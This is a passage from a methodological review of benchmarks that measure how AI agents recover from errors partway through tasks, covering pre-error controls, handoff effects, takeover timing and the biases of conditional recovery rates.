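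The five models averaged 11.2% in recovery, compared with 26.3% on the original benchmark, a relative fall of 57%. The ranking also changed. Claude 4 Sonnet had the best original score, 34.8%, but came third in recovery, while GPT-5 rose to first from an original score of only 20.2%. Letta concluded that recovery is an "orthogonal capability", although a ranking can change for other reasons. *Recovery-Bench*, an abstract for the NeurIPS 2025 conference, more cautiously calls resilience to a polluted history a "distinct metric".

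Letta also varied how much the agents saw of the failed attempt. In one version they received only the altered environment, in another they also received a summary of the earlier actions, and in a third they received the full list of actions. Performance was well below the original level with the environment alone, lower with the summary, and lowest with the full list. Both the damaged files and the record of earlier actions therefore seem to cause difficulty.

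The 57% fall is hard to interpret because Letta did not report whether the clean and recovery averages cover the same tasks. Keeping only the tasks that gpt-4o-mini failed removes the easiest ones. Suppose gpt-4o-mini had completed 10% of the tasks, and the five models completed 90% of those on average. To average 26.3% overall from a clean start, the five models would have had to complete (26.3 − 9) / 90 = 19.2% of the remaining tasks. The fall from 19.2% to 11.2% would then be 42%, not 57%.

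Lim and colleagues report clean scores for both the full set of 116 tasks and the 80 in their recovery test, which shows how large this effect can be. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 65.5% of the full set from a clean start. On the 80 tasks, it completed 55.0% from a clean start and 50.0% after an error. The choice of tasks therefore accounts for about two thirds of the apparent 15.5-point fall from 65.5% to 50.0%. Gemma-4-31B went from 48.3% on the full set to 42.5% after an error, but its clean score on the 80 tasks was only 37.5%. It did better after an error than from a clean start, perhaps because it also inherited useful work done before the error.

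The five models tested on Recovery-Bench are now far behind the best available, and Letta's list of research publications, which runs to June 2026, contains no later version of the benchmark. The benchmark's rankings are therefore mainly of historical interest.

### CUA-Recovery

Hu and colleagues' benchmark, CUA-Recovery, is much larger, with 2,250 checkpoints from 100 desktop workflows. An agent takes over immediately after the decisive error or 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 steps later, and can take up to 100 more steps. The main measure is the share of checkpoints from which the agent completes the task in at least one of three runs.

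The highest score across all six agents and all takeover points was 25.5%, by GPT 5.5. But each agent resumed only from its own failures, so the main results do not compare agents from the same starting states. GPT 5.5 had 69 checkpoints and OpenCUA-72B had 683. GPT 5.5's few failures probably came from unusually difficult tasks, so the table may understate its advantage.

The benchmark contains some matched comparisons. Hu and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on examples of successful recovery, named it ReRail-35B-A3B, and ran it on three other models' checkpoints. The table shows completion rates when the agents took over immediately after the error.

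| Source of the errors | Source model's own score | ReRail-35B-A3B's score |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 11.6% | 16.6% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 6.4% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 1.2% | 4.7% |

ReRail-35B-A3B is the same agent in every row, yet its score more than triples from the bottom row to the top. Its scores also provide a rough common baseline for comparing the source models. When each model was tested on its own errors, Kimi-K3 scored 1.8 times as high as EvoCUA-32B, but Kimi-K3's checkpoints were also easier for ReRail-35B-A3B. Kimi-K3 reached 70% of ReRail-35B-A3B's score on the same checkpoints and EvoCUA-32B reached 50%, so Kimi-K3's relative score was only 1.4 times as high.

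The small gap mentioned earlier between runs where the agent recognized the error and runs where it did not (15.6% against 12.2%) was in the same direction for all six agents and ranged from 0.4 to 6.3 points. Recognition may not cause the gap, since the errors that are easiest to notice may also be the easiest to repair.

These success rates also use a different standard from the main scores. One agent passed more than 31% of its individual runs both when it recognised the error and when it did not, yet no agent completed more than 25.5% of checkpoints in at least one of three runs. That would be impossible if both figures used the same test of success. The first figure probably comes from an automatic check of the final state, and the second from an AI judge.

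### Whose failures to use

Lim and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on the choice of source model. Six agents each attempted the 65 replayed cases, which came from failures by the same six. The table gives the number of tasks each agent completed, with separate columns for three of the sources.

| Agent taking over | Gemini Flash 3.0's errors (17) | Mobile-Agent-v3-32B's errors (10) | Qwen3-VL-2B's errors (10) | All six sources (65) |
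|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile-Agent-v3-32B | 14 | 3 | 1 | 27 |
| MAI-UI-8B | 9 | 2 | 0 | 20 |
| Gemini Flash 3.0 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 16 |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 7 | 2 | 0 | 14 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 8 | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 7 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Gemini Flash 3.0's errors make up about a quarter of the cases but account for more than half of the recoveries. An evaluator who used only those errors would conclude that recovery is common, while one who used only Qwen3-VL-2B's errors would find almost no recoveries and could not rank five of the six agents. Lim and colleagues attribute much of this difference to the kind of error. Gemini Flash 3.0 more often had the right plan but carried out a step badly, so another agent could redo the step. Qwen3-VL-2B more often pursued the wrong plan or repeated an action that wasn't working.

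The source of the errors affects the agents' scores more than their ranking. Mobile-Agent-v3-32B came first or tied for first on errors from every source. Lower in the ranking, Gemini Flash 3.0 beat GUI-Owl-32B on Gemini's own errors and lost to it on Mobile-Agent-v3-32B's, but by only one or two cases. With 9 to 17 cases per source, such reversals could easily be due to chance.

An agent is also at a disadvantage on its own failures. Suppose agents A and B each complete 50 of 100 tasks from a clean start, and B completes half of the tasks that A fails. If the evaluator tests both agents on A's 50 failures, B can already do 25 of those tasks and A can do none. B will probably look better at recovery even if the two are equally good at it. This may explain part of ReRail-35B-A3B's lead over Kimi-K3, which is much stronger from a clean start (66.9% against 24.5% on a related set of tasks).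 In Lim and colleagues' data, Qwen3-VL-2B and Qwen3-VL-4B recovered from none of their own errors.

Letta avoided this problem by using a source model that was not among the five it compared. But another model's failures might have produced a different ranking. A better design takes similar numbers of errors from several models outside the comparison and reports the results for each source separately. If the compared agents must also supply the errors, the evaluator should exclude each agent's results on its own errors.

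### Histories that another model wrote

Even with identical files, an agent may do better or worse depending on what it sees of the earlier work. Ganz, Nacson and colleagues tested this in *The Handoff Tax* (2026) on 500 software repair tasks, switching models partway through each one. The second model always kept the first one's edited files, but it received either the full history or only the task and a short message that another agent had worked on it. The table gives success rates averaged over seven switching points, and all the figures in a row cover the same tasks.

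| First model → second model | Full history | No history | Second model alone, from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 → Opus 4.7 | 69.2% | 72.4% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna → GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.5% | 79.7% | 83.7% |
| Opus 4.7 → Haiku 4.5 | 65.6% | 60.9% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol → GPT-5.6 Luna | 81.0% | 75.4% | 63.6% |

The stronger models did better without the weaker models' histories, while the weaker models benefited from seeing the stronger models' work. Removing the history eliminated three quarters of GPT-5.6 Sol's 16.2-point loss from taking over. It eliminated about a third of Opus 4.7's 10-point loss, so most of that loss presumably came from the edited files.

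Ganz and colleagues switched models at fixed points, not after errors, and the message about another agent may itself have helped by prompting the second model to check the files. Still, the result agrees with Letta's finding that the full action history was the most harmful version. It suggests that a test that shows strong agents the full history of a weak model's failures may understate how well they can repair the environment. For agents that work over several sessions, *New Model, Old Habits* (2026) reports that a weaker model's history lowers a stronger model's performance relative to a history of its own, even when the earlier sessions were equally correct, so inherited mistakes don't explain all of the harm.

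No way of presenting the earlier history is neutral for every agent. *AgentBaton* (2026) compares placing the history directly in the new model's context with leaving it in a log file. The log file worked better when a cheaper model handed over to a more capable one. When a more capable model handed over to a cheaper one, the better format depended on the source model and the point of handover. One possible reason is that some models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, don't reveal their full reasoning, so their histories contain actions with only part of the explanation.

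Some agents could also benefit from familiarity with the source model's style. Three of the five models in Recovery-Bench came from OpenAI, which also made the source model, gpt-4o-mini. Those three may have been able to follow its style more easily than Claude 4 Sonnet or Gemini 2.5 Pro. An evaluator can test for this by running every agent both with the full history and with the environment alone. If the ranking changes, part of the difference between the agents comes from how they handle the history rather than how well they repair the damage.

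### When the agent takes over and how many steps it has left

A later takeover gives the error more time to spread and can leave the original mistake out of the agent's view. Agents in CUA-Recovery see only the 20 most recent screenshots, so the mistake drops out of view when the takeover moves from 20 to 25 steps after the error. With that change, GPT 5.5 recognised more errors (21.0%, up from 16.2%) but completed fewer tasks (18.9%, down from 25.5%). Hu and colleagues suggest that the consequences become easier to see while their cause becomes harder to trace.

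That explanation is plausible, but the two takeover points don't cover the same failures. The researchers dropped a case once its error had become obvious or its recording had ended, so the number of checkpoints falls from 602 immediately after the error to 231 at 25 steps. In the remaining cases, the error stayed hidden for a long time. To isolate the effect of delay, an evaluator should compare takeover points using only the failures available at every point.

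The step limit also matters. Hu and colleagues allow 100 further steps wherever the agent takes over. Lim and colleagues give the agent only what is left of the task's original limit, so a source model that uses more steps before the handover leaves fewer for the agents being tested. With a 30-step limit and a checkpoint at step 24, an agent that needs four steps to repair the error and three to finish will fail, while one that needs three for each will succeed. A one-step difference would then produce scores of 0% and 100%. *Skill-Guided Continuation Distillation for GUI Agents* (2026) likewise links lower success after later handovers to having fewer steps left.

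It is usually fairer to allow the same number of new steps from every checkpoint. The limit should be high enough that few runs reach it, and the evaluator should report how many do. Some agents can issue several commands in one step, so a tight limit would reward that habit as well as skill at recovery.

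## Adding a control without the error

The agent that completes the most tasks after an error may not be the best at recovery, even when every agent resumes from the same faulty state with the same number of steps left. It may be better at the rest of the task, or better at continuing work that another model began. Suppose agent A completes 60% of a set of tasks after an error and agent B completes 45%. When both resume from the same trajectories one step earlier, before the error, A completes 70% and B 50%. A was 20 points ahead without the error, and the error lowered A's completion rate by 10 points and B's by only 5.

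The earlier run is a pre-error control. It shows what an agent does from almost the same position when there is no error to repair. *Recovery-Bench* has no such control, and Hu and colleagues' checkpoints all lie at or after the decisive error.

### The cost of the error

For each agent, the evaluator calculates:

cost of the error = success rate resumed just before it − success rate resumed just after it

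Both runs share the task, the history up to the error, the progress already made and the number of steps left, to within one step. Subtracting one run's score from the other's removes most of the effect of these factors and much of the effect of the agent's general skill at the remaining work. To compare two agents, the evaluator then subtracts one agent's drop in score from the other's, which gives a difference of differences. In the example, A drops 10 points and B drops 5, so the result is 5 points in B's favour, the same amount by which A's lead shrank, from 20 points to 15.

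### Checkpoints on both sides of an error

AndroidFlux, a smartphone benchmark that Lim and colleagues released in October 2026, has checkpoints before and after an error. Its tasks come from AndroidWorld, a set of 116 phone tasks with automatic checks. For each case, the researchers found the first error in a recorded trajectory, meaning the earliest action that failed to advance the task. All earlier actions are therefore supposed to be correct. Agents resume one step before the error, immediately after it, or one action later.

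The pre-error control exists for 65 of the 80 cases in the smaller, human-checked set and for all 312 cases in the larger set. The larger set's cases come from 104 tasks and 21 source models. The table gives success rates on the larger set for six of the agents tested.

| Agent | Clean start | Just before the error | Just after the error | Cost of the error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-7B | 56.73% | 40.38% | 27.24% | 13.14 |
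| Qwen3.8-27B | 50.00% | 47.12% | 37.82% | 9.30 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 43.27% | 51.60% | 44.55% | 7.05 |
| MobileRun | 79.81% | 69.87% | 66.99% | 2.88 |
| Gemini Flash 3.0 | 46.15% | 41.35% | 39.74% | 1.61 |
| Gemini Flash 3.8 | 58.65% | 58.33% | 61.54% | −3.21 |

From a clean start, GUI-Owl-7B, a small model trained to operate screens, beats the larger general-purpose model Gemma-4-31B by 13.5 points. When both resume after an error, Gemma-4-31B leads by 17.3 points. Without a control, this swing of almost 31 points would look like a huge difference in recovery skill. But Gemma-4-31B already leads by 11.2 points when both resume just before the error. So 24.7 points of the swing come from resuming partway through a trajectory, usually one that another agent wrote, and only about 6 points come from the error. Those 6 points are the difference between the two models' changes in score from before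 the error to after it (13.14 − 7.05).

However, Gemma-4-31B had an advantage in the larger set because it was continuing its own work much more often. It had generated 91 of the 312 histories, while GUI-Owl-7B had generated 17.

The result looks different in the smaller set, where neither agent supplied any of the histories. Starting just before the error, GUI-Owl-7B completed 27 of the 65 tasks and Gemma-4-31B completed 26. Starting just after it, they completed 16 and 24. The error lowered GUI-Owl-7B's completion rate by 16.9 percentage points and Gemma-4-31B's by 3.1, a difference of almost 14 points. GUI-Owl-7B led by 8.8 points from a clean start (on all 80 tasks) and trailed by 12.3 just after the error, so the error accounts for roughly two thirds of the swing in this set.

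In both sets, the error appears to hurt Gemma-4-31B less, but the sets differ in how much of the reversal this explains. The direction of the difference is more credible than either estimate of its size, because the 14 points correspond to only nine cases and repeated runs varied. When Lim and colleagues ran GUI-Owl-7B four more times from the checkpoint after the error, it completed between 14 and 20 of the 65 tasks.

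The control also changes the interpretation of one of the benchmark's most striking results. MobileRun, a harness that adds reflection and replanning to an ordinary model, raised Gemini Flash 3.0's success after an error from 39.7% to 67.0%. Lim and colleagues present this as their strongest example of better recovery. But MobileRun raised success just before the error by about as much, from 41.3% to 69.9%. It clearly makes the agent better at the tasks, but the larger set contains no sign that it reduces how much an error lowers the agent's success.

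### Early errors, late errors and the first step of a repair

Lim and colleagues call the gap between the two checkpoints the gain from rewinding, since it is what an agent would gain if someone returned it to the moment before its mistake. Across 18 agents, the gap averaged 8.8 points when the error came within the first three steps, 7.7 after four to six steps, and 3.4 when it came later. Over all 312 cases, it averaged about 6.8 points.

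They suggest that an early mistake leaves little history behind it, so a second attempt takes little work and is effective. Late errors may also occur mainly in long, difficult tasks, where agents often fail anyway, so an error lowers their success rate less. Either way, the average drop in an agent's success rate depends on how early its errors occur, so two agents' drops are comparable only over the same cases.

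For the checkpoints after one further action, Lim and colleagues made the first move of the repair for the agent. They took this move from a recovery attempt that had succeeded in one version and from one that had failed in the other. Using the move from the successful attempt made little difference after errors in the first three steps (−1.0 points), but it added 7.6 points after errors at steps four to six and 5.9 points after later ones. Agents apparently have more trouble choosing the first step of a repair when the error comes later in a task.

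These scores shouldn't be compared directly with those immediately after the error, because they cover fewer cases. The researchers needed a successful attempt to copy from, so in the smaller set they dropped the 13 cases, out of 65, from which no agent had recovered. GUI-Owl-7B completed 24.6% of tasks after the error and 34.6% after receiving an action from a failed attempt. Most of that rise comes from dropping the 13 cases, which alone turns its 16 successes out of 65 (25%) into 16 out of 52 (31%).

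### What the comparison assumes

The subtraction works only if the checkpoints fall on either side of the one error that matters. The measured effect is close to zero if the true error came earlier, because both runs then contain it, or if the labelled step was harmless, because neither run then contains an error. Wrong labels therefore make errors look less harmful than they are. At the labelling accuracy that Lim and colleagues report, this might shrink the measured effects in the larger set by around a tenth. The histories from Hu and colleagues would suit a pre-error control well because each contains exactly one error.

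A less obvious problem is that an agent in the control run can make the same mistake itself. Suppose an agent succeeds 60% of the time if it avoids the error and 30% of the time after making it. If it never repeats the error in the control run, the measured cost is the full 30 points. If it repeats the error half the time, its success rate in the control run is 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 30 = 45%, and the measured cost falls to 15 points. An agent that always repeats the error has a measured cost of zero, however badly it recovers. In general, if the agent repeats the error with probability m, then:

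measured cost = (1 − m) × (success without the error − success after the error)

An agent is especially likely to repeat an error when it resumes from its own history, which could have made Gemma-4-31B's measured drop in success rate too small in the larger set. In the extreme case, both agents repeat all of their own errors, and those cases contribute nothing to the measured drop. Gemma-4-31B's net loss of 22 successes then comes from the other 221 cases, a drop of 10.0 points, and GUI-Owl-7B's net loss of 41 comes from 295 cases, a drop of 13.9 points. The difference between the agents would be 4 points instead of 6. Gemini Flash 3.0 supplied 72 of the histories, so its very small drop may also be understated.

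An evaluator can avoid most of this problem by excluding each agent's own histories and reporting how often control runs repeat the error. Injecting the error avoids it altogether, because the evaluator decides whether the error occurs.

The control can also come after the error, with the harness undoing the damage before the agent continues. When Dokme and colleagues did this, success was 44.4 points higher than when the agent got no help (95% interval 30.0 to 60.0). That gap is far larger than the average of 6.8 points in AndroidFlux, because their agents almost never fixed these errors unaided and so couldn't pass the task check. This control is also imperfect, since the history still shows the error and its correction, and agents sometimes undid the correction.

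The comparison also assumes that taking over another agent's work affects an agent equally in both runs. An agent that distrusts inherited work and rechecks everything might lose time in the control run but catch the error in the run that contains it. The measured effect of the error would then be small partly because the agent distrusts other agents' work, and it might do worse with errors in its own work.

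Finally, percentage points may not be the right scale. Suppose an error halves every agent's chance of success. An agent that starts at 80% loses 40 points and one that starts at 20% loses 10, although the proportional effect is the same. It therefore helps to report the share of pre-error success that remains. In the larger AndroidFlux set, Gemma-4-31B kept 86% of its pre-error success and GUI-Owl-7B kept 67%, and the error hurt GUI-Owl-7B more on both scales. When the two scales give different answers about which agent was hurt more, the evaluator has to justify the choice of scale.

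### Why a clean start is not enough

An agent that resumes just before an error differs in several ways from one that starts afresh. It inherits completed steps, sees a history it may not have written, and may have fewer steps left. It also immediately faces a step that another agent got wrong. A clean run is therefore not an equivalent control, though it seems simpler because most benchmarks already include one.

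AndroidFlux's clean scores on the larger set also rest on less data than they seem to, because they come from a single run of each of the 104 tasks, with each result counted three times.

Bang and colleagues compared these starting points using EvoCUA-32B's own histories. They took desktop tasks the agent had failed, found the step where each attempt went wrong, and let the agent try again up to five times. Resuming one step before the error succeeded more often than restarting from scratch, especially when the agent had few attempts. Resuming from a randomly chosen earlier step also did better than restarting. But restarting can do better when the history comes from a weaker model, as it did when Ganz and colleagues had Opus 4.7 take over from Haiku 4.5.

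Agents also differ in how well they take over another agent's work. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, interrupted a Qwen model at 181 points during software repair tasks and had three models continue from the same files. With no record of the earlier work, the same Qwen model completed 46.4% of the tasks and Devstral, a model from Mistral, completed 34.3%. With the full log, they completed 52.5% and 49.2%, so the gap fell from 12 points to 3. *New Model, Old Habits* proposes that a history can have such effects when the new model picks up the earlier model's reasoning patterns and ways of using tools. A pre-error control removes much of this influence from the comparison because the agent inherits nearly the same history in both runs.

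*ContinuityBench* (2026) offers a way to measure the effect of taking over a task partway through, separately from the effect of an error. It runs an agent on an existing benchmark without interruption, then interrupts the task at a controlled point and has the agent resume from the live environment. The benchmark's own check scores both runs. Across three benchmarks, with GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash as the agents, average success fell from 41.7% to 28.0%. An evaluator who compared clean runs with recovery runs could easily have attributed a drop of that size to an error.

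The framework also varies what the resuming agent is told about the earlier work. A structured summary led to better results than a summary with the full action history in 11 of 18 settings, so how much performance drops after a takeover depends on the format of the handover.

Combining this design with checkpoints around an error would split an agent's total loss in two. If an agent completes 60% of tasks without interruption, 50% when it resumes before an error and 35% when it resumes after the error, taking over accounts for 10 points of the loss and the error for 15. The evaluator needs these figures for each agent, because an average over two models can hide that one loses much more from taking over. The interruptions should also be harmless in themselves. *ContinuityBench* is partly about tool failures, so some of its 13.7-point drop may come from the interruptions and not from having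 to resume.

### Rescue and harm

A different kind of control is useful for testing a recovery procedure, such as a harness that automatically rechecks the environment. The evaluator copies the run at one point and continues it twice, once with the procedure and once without. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the result a rescue if the run succeeds only with the procedure, and a harm if it succeeds only without it.

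These two outcomes determine the average effect. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the difference between the two continuations is +1 for a rescue, −1 for a harm and 0 when both continuations end the same way. Averaging over all the runs gives:

mean effect = rescue rate − harm rate

In 100 runs, a mean effect of 5 points could therefore come from 5 rescues and no harms, or from 30 rescues and 25 harms. The second procedure is much riskier, but both change the overall success rate by the same amount.

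Xiao and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-14B on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks performed through text commands. A quarter of the way through each task, they sometimes replaced what the agent saw with an observation from two actions earlier. The procedure they tested was a refresh, in which the harness observes the environment again and shows the agent the result.

Across 106 tasks, refreshing an outdated observation rescued 17 runs and harmed 10, a net gain of 6.6 percentage points. When the observation was already correct, refreshing rescued 2 runs and harmed 6, a net loss of 3.8 points. The gain for outdated observations may be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from −2.8 to 16.0 points. In a second group of 100 tasks, the effect was a gain of 4 points for outdated observations and zero for correct ones. The counts show that refreshing can derail runs that would otherwise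 have succeeded, even when the agent's information was outdated.

Xiao and colleagues also tested why refreshing helped by running a version that looked at the environment but hid the result from the agent. With outdated observations and a delay of four actions, the full refresh rescued ten tasks, and the version with the hidden result rescued eight of the same ten. Most of the rescues therefore didn't require up-to-date information. Perhaps the extra action was enough to break a bad pattern. An evaluator who had tested only the full refresh would probably have attributed the rescues to the new information.

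These comparisons measure the recovery procedure, not the agent's own skill at recovering, because the harness both decides to refresh and carries it out. An agent that habitually checked its environment again after a puzzling result would fix the problem in both continuations, so refreshing would seem to help it little. An agent that recovers poorly could show a much larger effect.

The same study's runs without a refresh measure the agent's own skill better. In a separate set of 75 tasks, Qwen3-14B completed 61 when its observations were correct and 45 when one of them was two actions out of date. The outdated observation therefore lowered the unaided agent's completion rate by 21.3 percentage points. Because the researchers controlled whether the fault occurred, the agent couldn't repeat it in the control run. Running a second agent under the same two conditions would give the difference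 between the two agents' drops.

Xiao and colleagues used their paired runs to train a program that decides when to refresh. In 300 runs on those 75 tasks, it raised success from 70.3% to 73.3%, rescuing 11 runs and harming 2, and it never intervened when the observation was correct. This makes the harness more useful, but again we learn little about how well Qwen3-14B recovers by itself.

Whether a procedure helps overall also depends on how often the agent fails without it, because only runs that would have failed can be rescued and only runs that would have succeeded can be harmed. If an intervention rescues 20% of failing runs and harms 20% of succeeding ones, it raises the success rate of an agent that fails 70% of the time by 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 20 = 8 percentage points, and lowers that of an agent that fails 30% of the time by the same amount. Comparing two agents by how much an intervention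 helps them would therefore tend to favour the weaker one. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) counts the same two outcomes as recoveries and disruptions, though its paired runs start from the beginning of the task. With Qwen-3-8B on HotPotQA, a set of multi-step factual questions, interventions produced 7 recoveries and 11 disruptions, so they caused more failures than they prevented.

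*AgentRewind* (2026) starts two runs from identical copies of a failed state and lets the agent in one of them return to an earlier point whenever it chooses. Both runs receive the same record of the failure and the same request to work out what went wrong, so this information can't explain a difference between them. The difference reflects both the value of being able to rewind and the agent's judgement about when to do it. To separate the two, an evaluator could add a third run in which the harness chooses when to rewind.

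## Counting only tasks the agent can solve without the fault

A pre-error control needs checkpoints from before and after an error, which few benchmarks have. Evaluators who inject the fault themselves can use a simpler control. The agent attempts each task twice from the start, once with the fault and once without it, and the faulted run counts only if the clean run succeeded. The conditional recovery rate is the share of counted runs that succeed. Since the agent does all the work itself in both runs, the comparison isn't affected by any drop in performance from taking over another agent's trajectory.

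### From the raw rate to the conditional rate

The law of total probability shows what the condition removes. A faulted run can succeed on a task the agent would have completed anyway or on one it would have failed, so:

P(success | fault) = P(success | fault, solvable) × P(solvable) + P(success | fault, unsolvable) × P(unsolvable)

"Solvable" means the paired clean run succeeded. The left side is the raw recovery rate, P(solvable) is the clean success rate, and the factor in front of it is the conditional recovery rate. The last term is usually close to zero, because an agent that fails a task under normal conditions rarely completes it when a tool breaks. So the raw rate is roughly the conditional rate multiplied by the clean success rate, and conditioning on solvable tasks removes the clean success rate.

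*UndoBench*, released in October 2026, applies this method to business workflows such as renewing a subscription or migrating a database. Its main experiment combined 12 tasks, two small open-weight models (Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B), two harnesses, three recovery procedures and 20 random seeds, for a total of 2,880 pairs of runs.

| | Runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clean runs that succeeded | 2,406 of 2,880 | 83.54% |
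| Faulted runs that succeeded (raw recovery rate) | 1,124 of 2,880 | 39.03% |
| Faulted runs that succeeded, where the clean run also did (conditional recovery rate) | 1,124 of 2,406 | 46.72% |

The numerator is 1,124 in both of the last two rows, so no faulted run succeeded where its paired clean run had failed. The last term of the equation is therefore zero, and the raw rate of 39.03% equals 0.4672 × 0.8354. Counting only tasks the agent solved without the fault raises the score by less than 8 points, to 46.72%. Of the 1,756 faulted runs that failed, 474 were paired with clean runs that also failed. The other 1,282 failed only when the fault was present, and they account for the whole drop from 83.54% to 39.03%.

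### The lost acknowledgment

The fault in this experiment is a lost acknowledgment. Suppose an agent asks a payment service to charge a customer $1,200 for a renewal. The service makes the charge, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, and the agent sees only an error. If the agent resends the request, the customer may pay twice.

When such an error occurs, the first of the three recovery procedures, naive retry, repeats the failed call up to three times, waiting longer each time. The second attaches a label called an idempotency key to each request, so that a server that supports such keys can recognise and ignore repeated requests. The third, EvoUndo-RB1, keeps its own log of changes, but in this experiment it could not query the server to find out what had happened, so on most tasks it also just retried.

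UndoBench checks for harm such as a double charge by inspecting the final state of the databases, code repositories and storage, along with a log of every request that took effect. A run succeeds only if it reaches the goal and each required effect occurs exactly once. The researchers tested these checks on 72 cases, most with a deliberate mistake such as a duplicated or missing change, and the checks gave the correct result on all 72. With naive retry, 512 of 960 faulted runs (53.33%) produced a duplicate.

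Both runs in a pair use the same random seed so that they share the same task details and, as far as possible, the same chance outcomes. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) argues more generally that evaluations should let models draw on a shared source of randomness. In UndoBench's later experiments with commercially hosted models, the researchers audited 5,032 pairs with a successful clean run and found that the prompts were identical up to the fault in all of them. However, providers of hosted models don't guarantee identical output for identical prompts, so the two runs can still diverge for reasons unrelated to the fault.

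### Every agent gets its own test

The conditional rate has a serious flaw for comparing agents. It counts only the tasks each agent can complete without the fault, and a weak agent may complete only the easy ones. If recovery is also easier on those tasks, the weak agent gets an easier recovery test.

A hypothetical suite has 60 short tasks and 40 long ones. Two agents are equally good at recovery on every task. Among the tasks it can complete without a fault, each agent recovers from 75% of faults on short tasks and 25% on long ones. Neither ever succeeds after a fault on a task it can't complete without one.

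| | Weak agent | Strong agent |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks completed in clean runs | 56 | 60 |
| Short tasks recovered | 42 | 45 |
| Long tasks completed in clean runs | 4 | 40 |
| Long tasks recovered | 1 | 10 |
| Raw recovery rate | 43 of 100 (43%) | 55 of 100 (55%) |
| Conditional recovery rate | 43 of 60 (72%) | 55 of 100 (55%) |
| Conditional rate on the 60 tasks both complete | 43 of 60 (72%) | 43 of 60 (72%) |

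The two agents are equally good at recovery, but the strong agent scores 12 points higher on the raw rate and the weak agent scores 17 points higher on the conditional rate. Only the last row compares them correctly, because it uses the common solvable set, the tasks that every compared agent can complete in clean runs.

Hu (2026) found something very similar in *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs*. Quantization shrinks a model by storing its numbers less precisely. Hu compared 8-bit and 4-bit versions of the same models on 20 order-processing tasks. One tool call was made to fail, but the same call succeeded if the agent repeated it. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B with one of five prompts.

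| Tasks counted | 8-bit | 4-bit | 8-bit minus 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each version's own clean successes (19 and 10 tasks) | 82.5% | 100% | −17.5 points |
| The nine tasks both versions completed | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| All 20 tasks, with a clean failure scored as zero | 78.3% | 50% | +28.3 points |

The same runs put the 4-bit version ahead, the two versions level, or the 8-bit version ahead, depending on which tasks count. The 8-bit version recovered every time on the nine shared tasks, so all its failed recoveries came from the ten tasks that the 4-bit version couldn't complete even without a fault. It still recovered about 67% of the time on those ten, but the own-set comparison counts them only for the 8-bit version, which lowers its score.

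Matching the tasks doesn't always remove a difference. With another prompt, the 8-bit Llama led by 14.4 points when each version was scored on its own set of tasks, a gap that could have been due to chance, and by 20.2 points on the 14 shared tasks (95% interval 4.8 to 39.3). For a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, the 4-bit version led by 50 points with one prompt, and the 8-bit version led by 35 points with another. Both comparisons used the same ten shared tasks, so the choice of tasks can't explain the reversal, and the prompt must have changed how the two versions responded to failures.

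The solvable set also depends on the scoring rule. In the experiment in the table, the 8-bit Llama often submitted an arithmetic expression such as "200.0 * 0.5" when the prompt asked for a number. Hu's main analysis accepted these answers. A strict rule rejected them and also required correctly formatted output throughout. Under that rule, the shared set shrank from nine tasks to six and the 4-bit version led by 33.3 points. The strict rule measures how well an agent follows the output format as well as how well it recovers. Some deployments need correct formatting, but the evaluator has to choose the rule before working out which tasks each agent can solve.

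### The price of a common set

Using a common set makes the comparison fair but discards data, including 36 of the 40 long tasks in the example with short and long tasks. If the strong agent were exceptionally good at recovering on long tasks, the common set would hardly show it. The result applies only to the shared tasks. These are usually the easier ones, and both agents may recover on them so often that no difference can appear, as in Hu's nine tasks.

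Comparing more agents leaves fewer tasks that all of them can solve. If each agent can complete 80% of the tasks and their failures are unrelated, two agents share 64% of the tasks and five share only 33%. Real agents tend to fail on the same tasks, so the overlap is usually larger, but one weak agent can still rule out most of the suite. When Hu required both versions of Qwen to complete a task with all five prompts, only three tasks remained, and no difference could be distinguished from chance.

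An evaluator can reduce this problem by comparing agents two at a time, each pair on the tasks both can complete. The results then don't combine into a single ranking, because A may beat B on one set of tasks and B may beat C on another. It also helps to report the success rate under faults on the full suite, as Hu recommends for deployment decisions. A user choosing between the two versions of Llama cares that one can't do half the tasks.

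When each task has several clean runs, two agents' conditional rates can differ even if they share the same tasks and recover equally well on each. Suppose both agents recover from 80% of faults on task A and 20% on task B. The first completes each task in all 20 of its clean runs, so its conditional rate is (16 + 4) / 40 = 50%. The second completes A in all 20 but B in only 5, so its rate is (16 + 1) / 25 = 68%. The second agent's rate is higher because it gives more weight to A, the easier task. Calculating a rate for each task and then averaging the tasks equally corrects this and gives both agents 50%.

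UndoBench's comparison of its two open-weight models is open to this objection because it pools the runs. On the ten tasks that both models could complete, the larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, had a conditional rate of 44.50%, and the smaller one, Llama-3.2-3B, had 54.17%. This doesn't establish that the smaller model recovers better, since the 95% interval for the difference runs from 27.08 points in its favour to 7.73 points in the larger model's. The interval is wide because there are only ten tasks, and more seeds on the same tasks would do little to narrow it.

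The counts behind these percentages also don't match the rest of the paper. They include 2,010 successful clean runs, but the task-by-task results imply at least 2,166 for any ten qualifying tasks, so the comparison seems to omit some runs without explanation. It doesn't settle whether the small model recovers better.

In one of the two excluded tasks, the agent replaces a stored file and cleans up afterwards. All 240 clean runs of this task failed, so its conditional rate is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. Scoring it as 0% would penalize the agents for poor recovery when nobody has tested their recovery, so the researchers left the task out of the conditional rate and kept it in the raw one.

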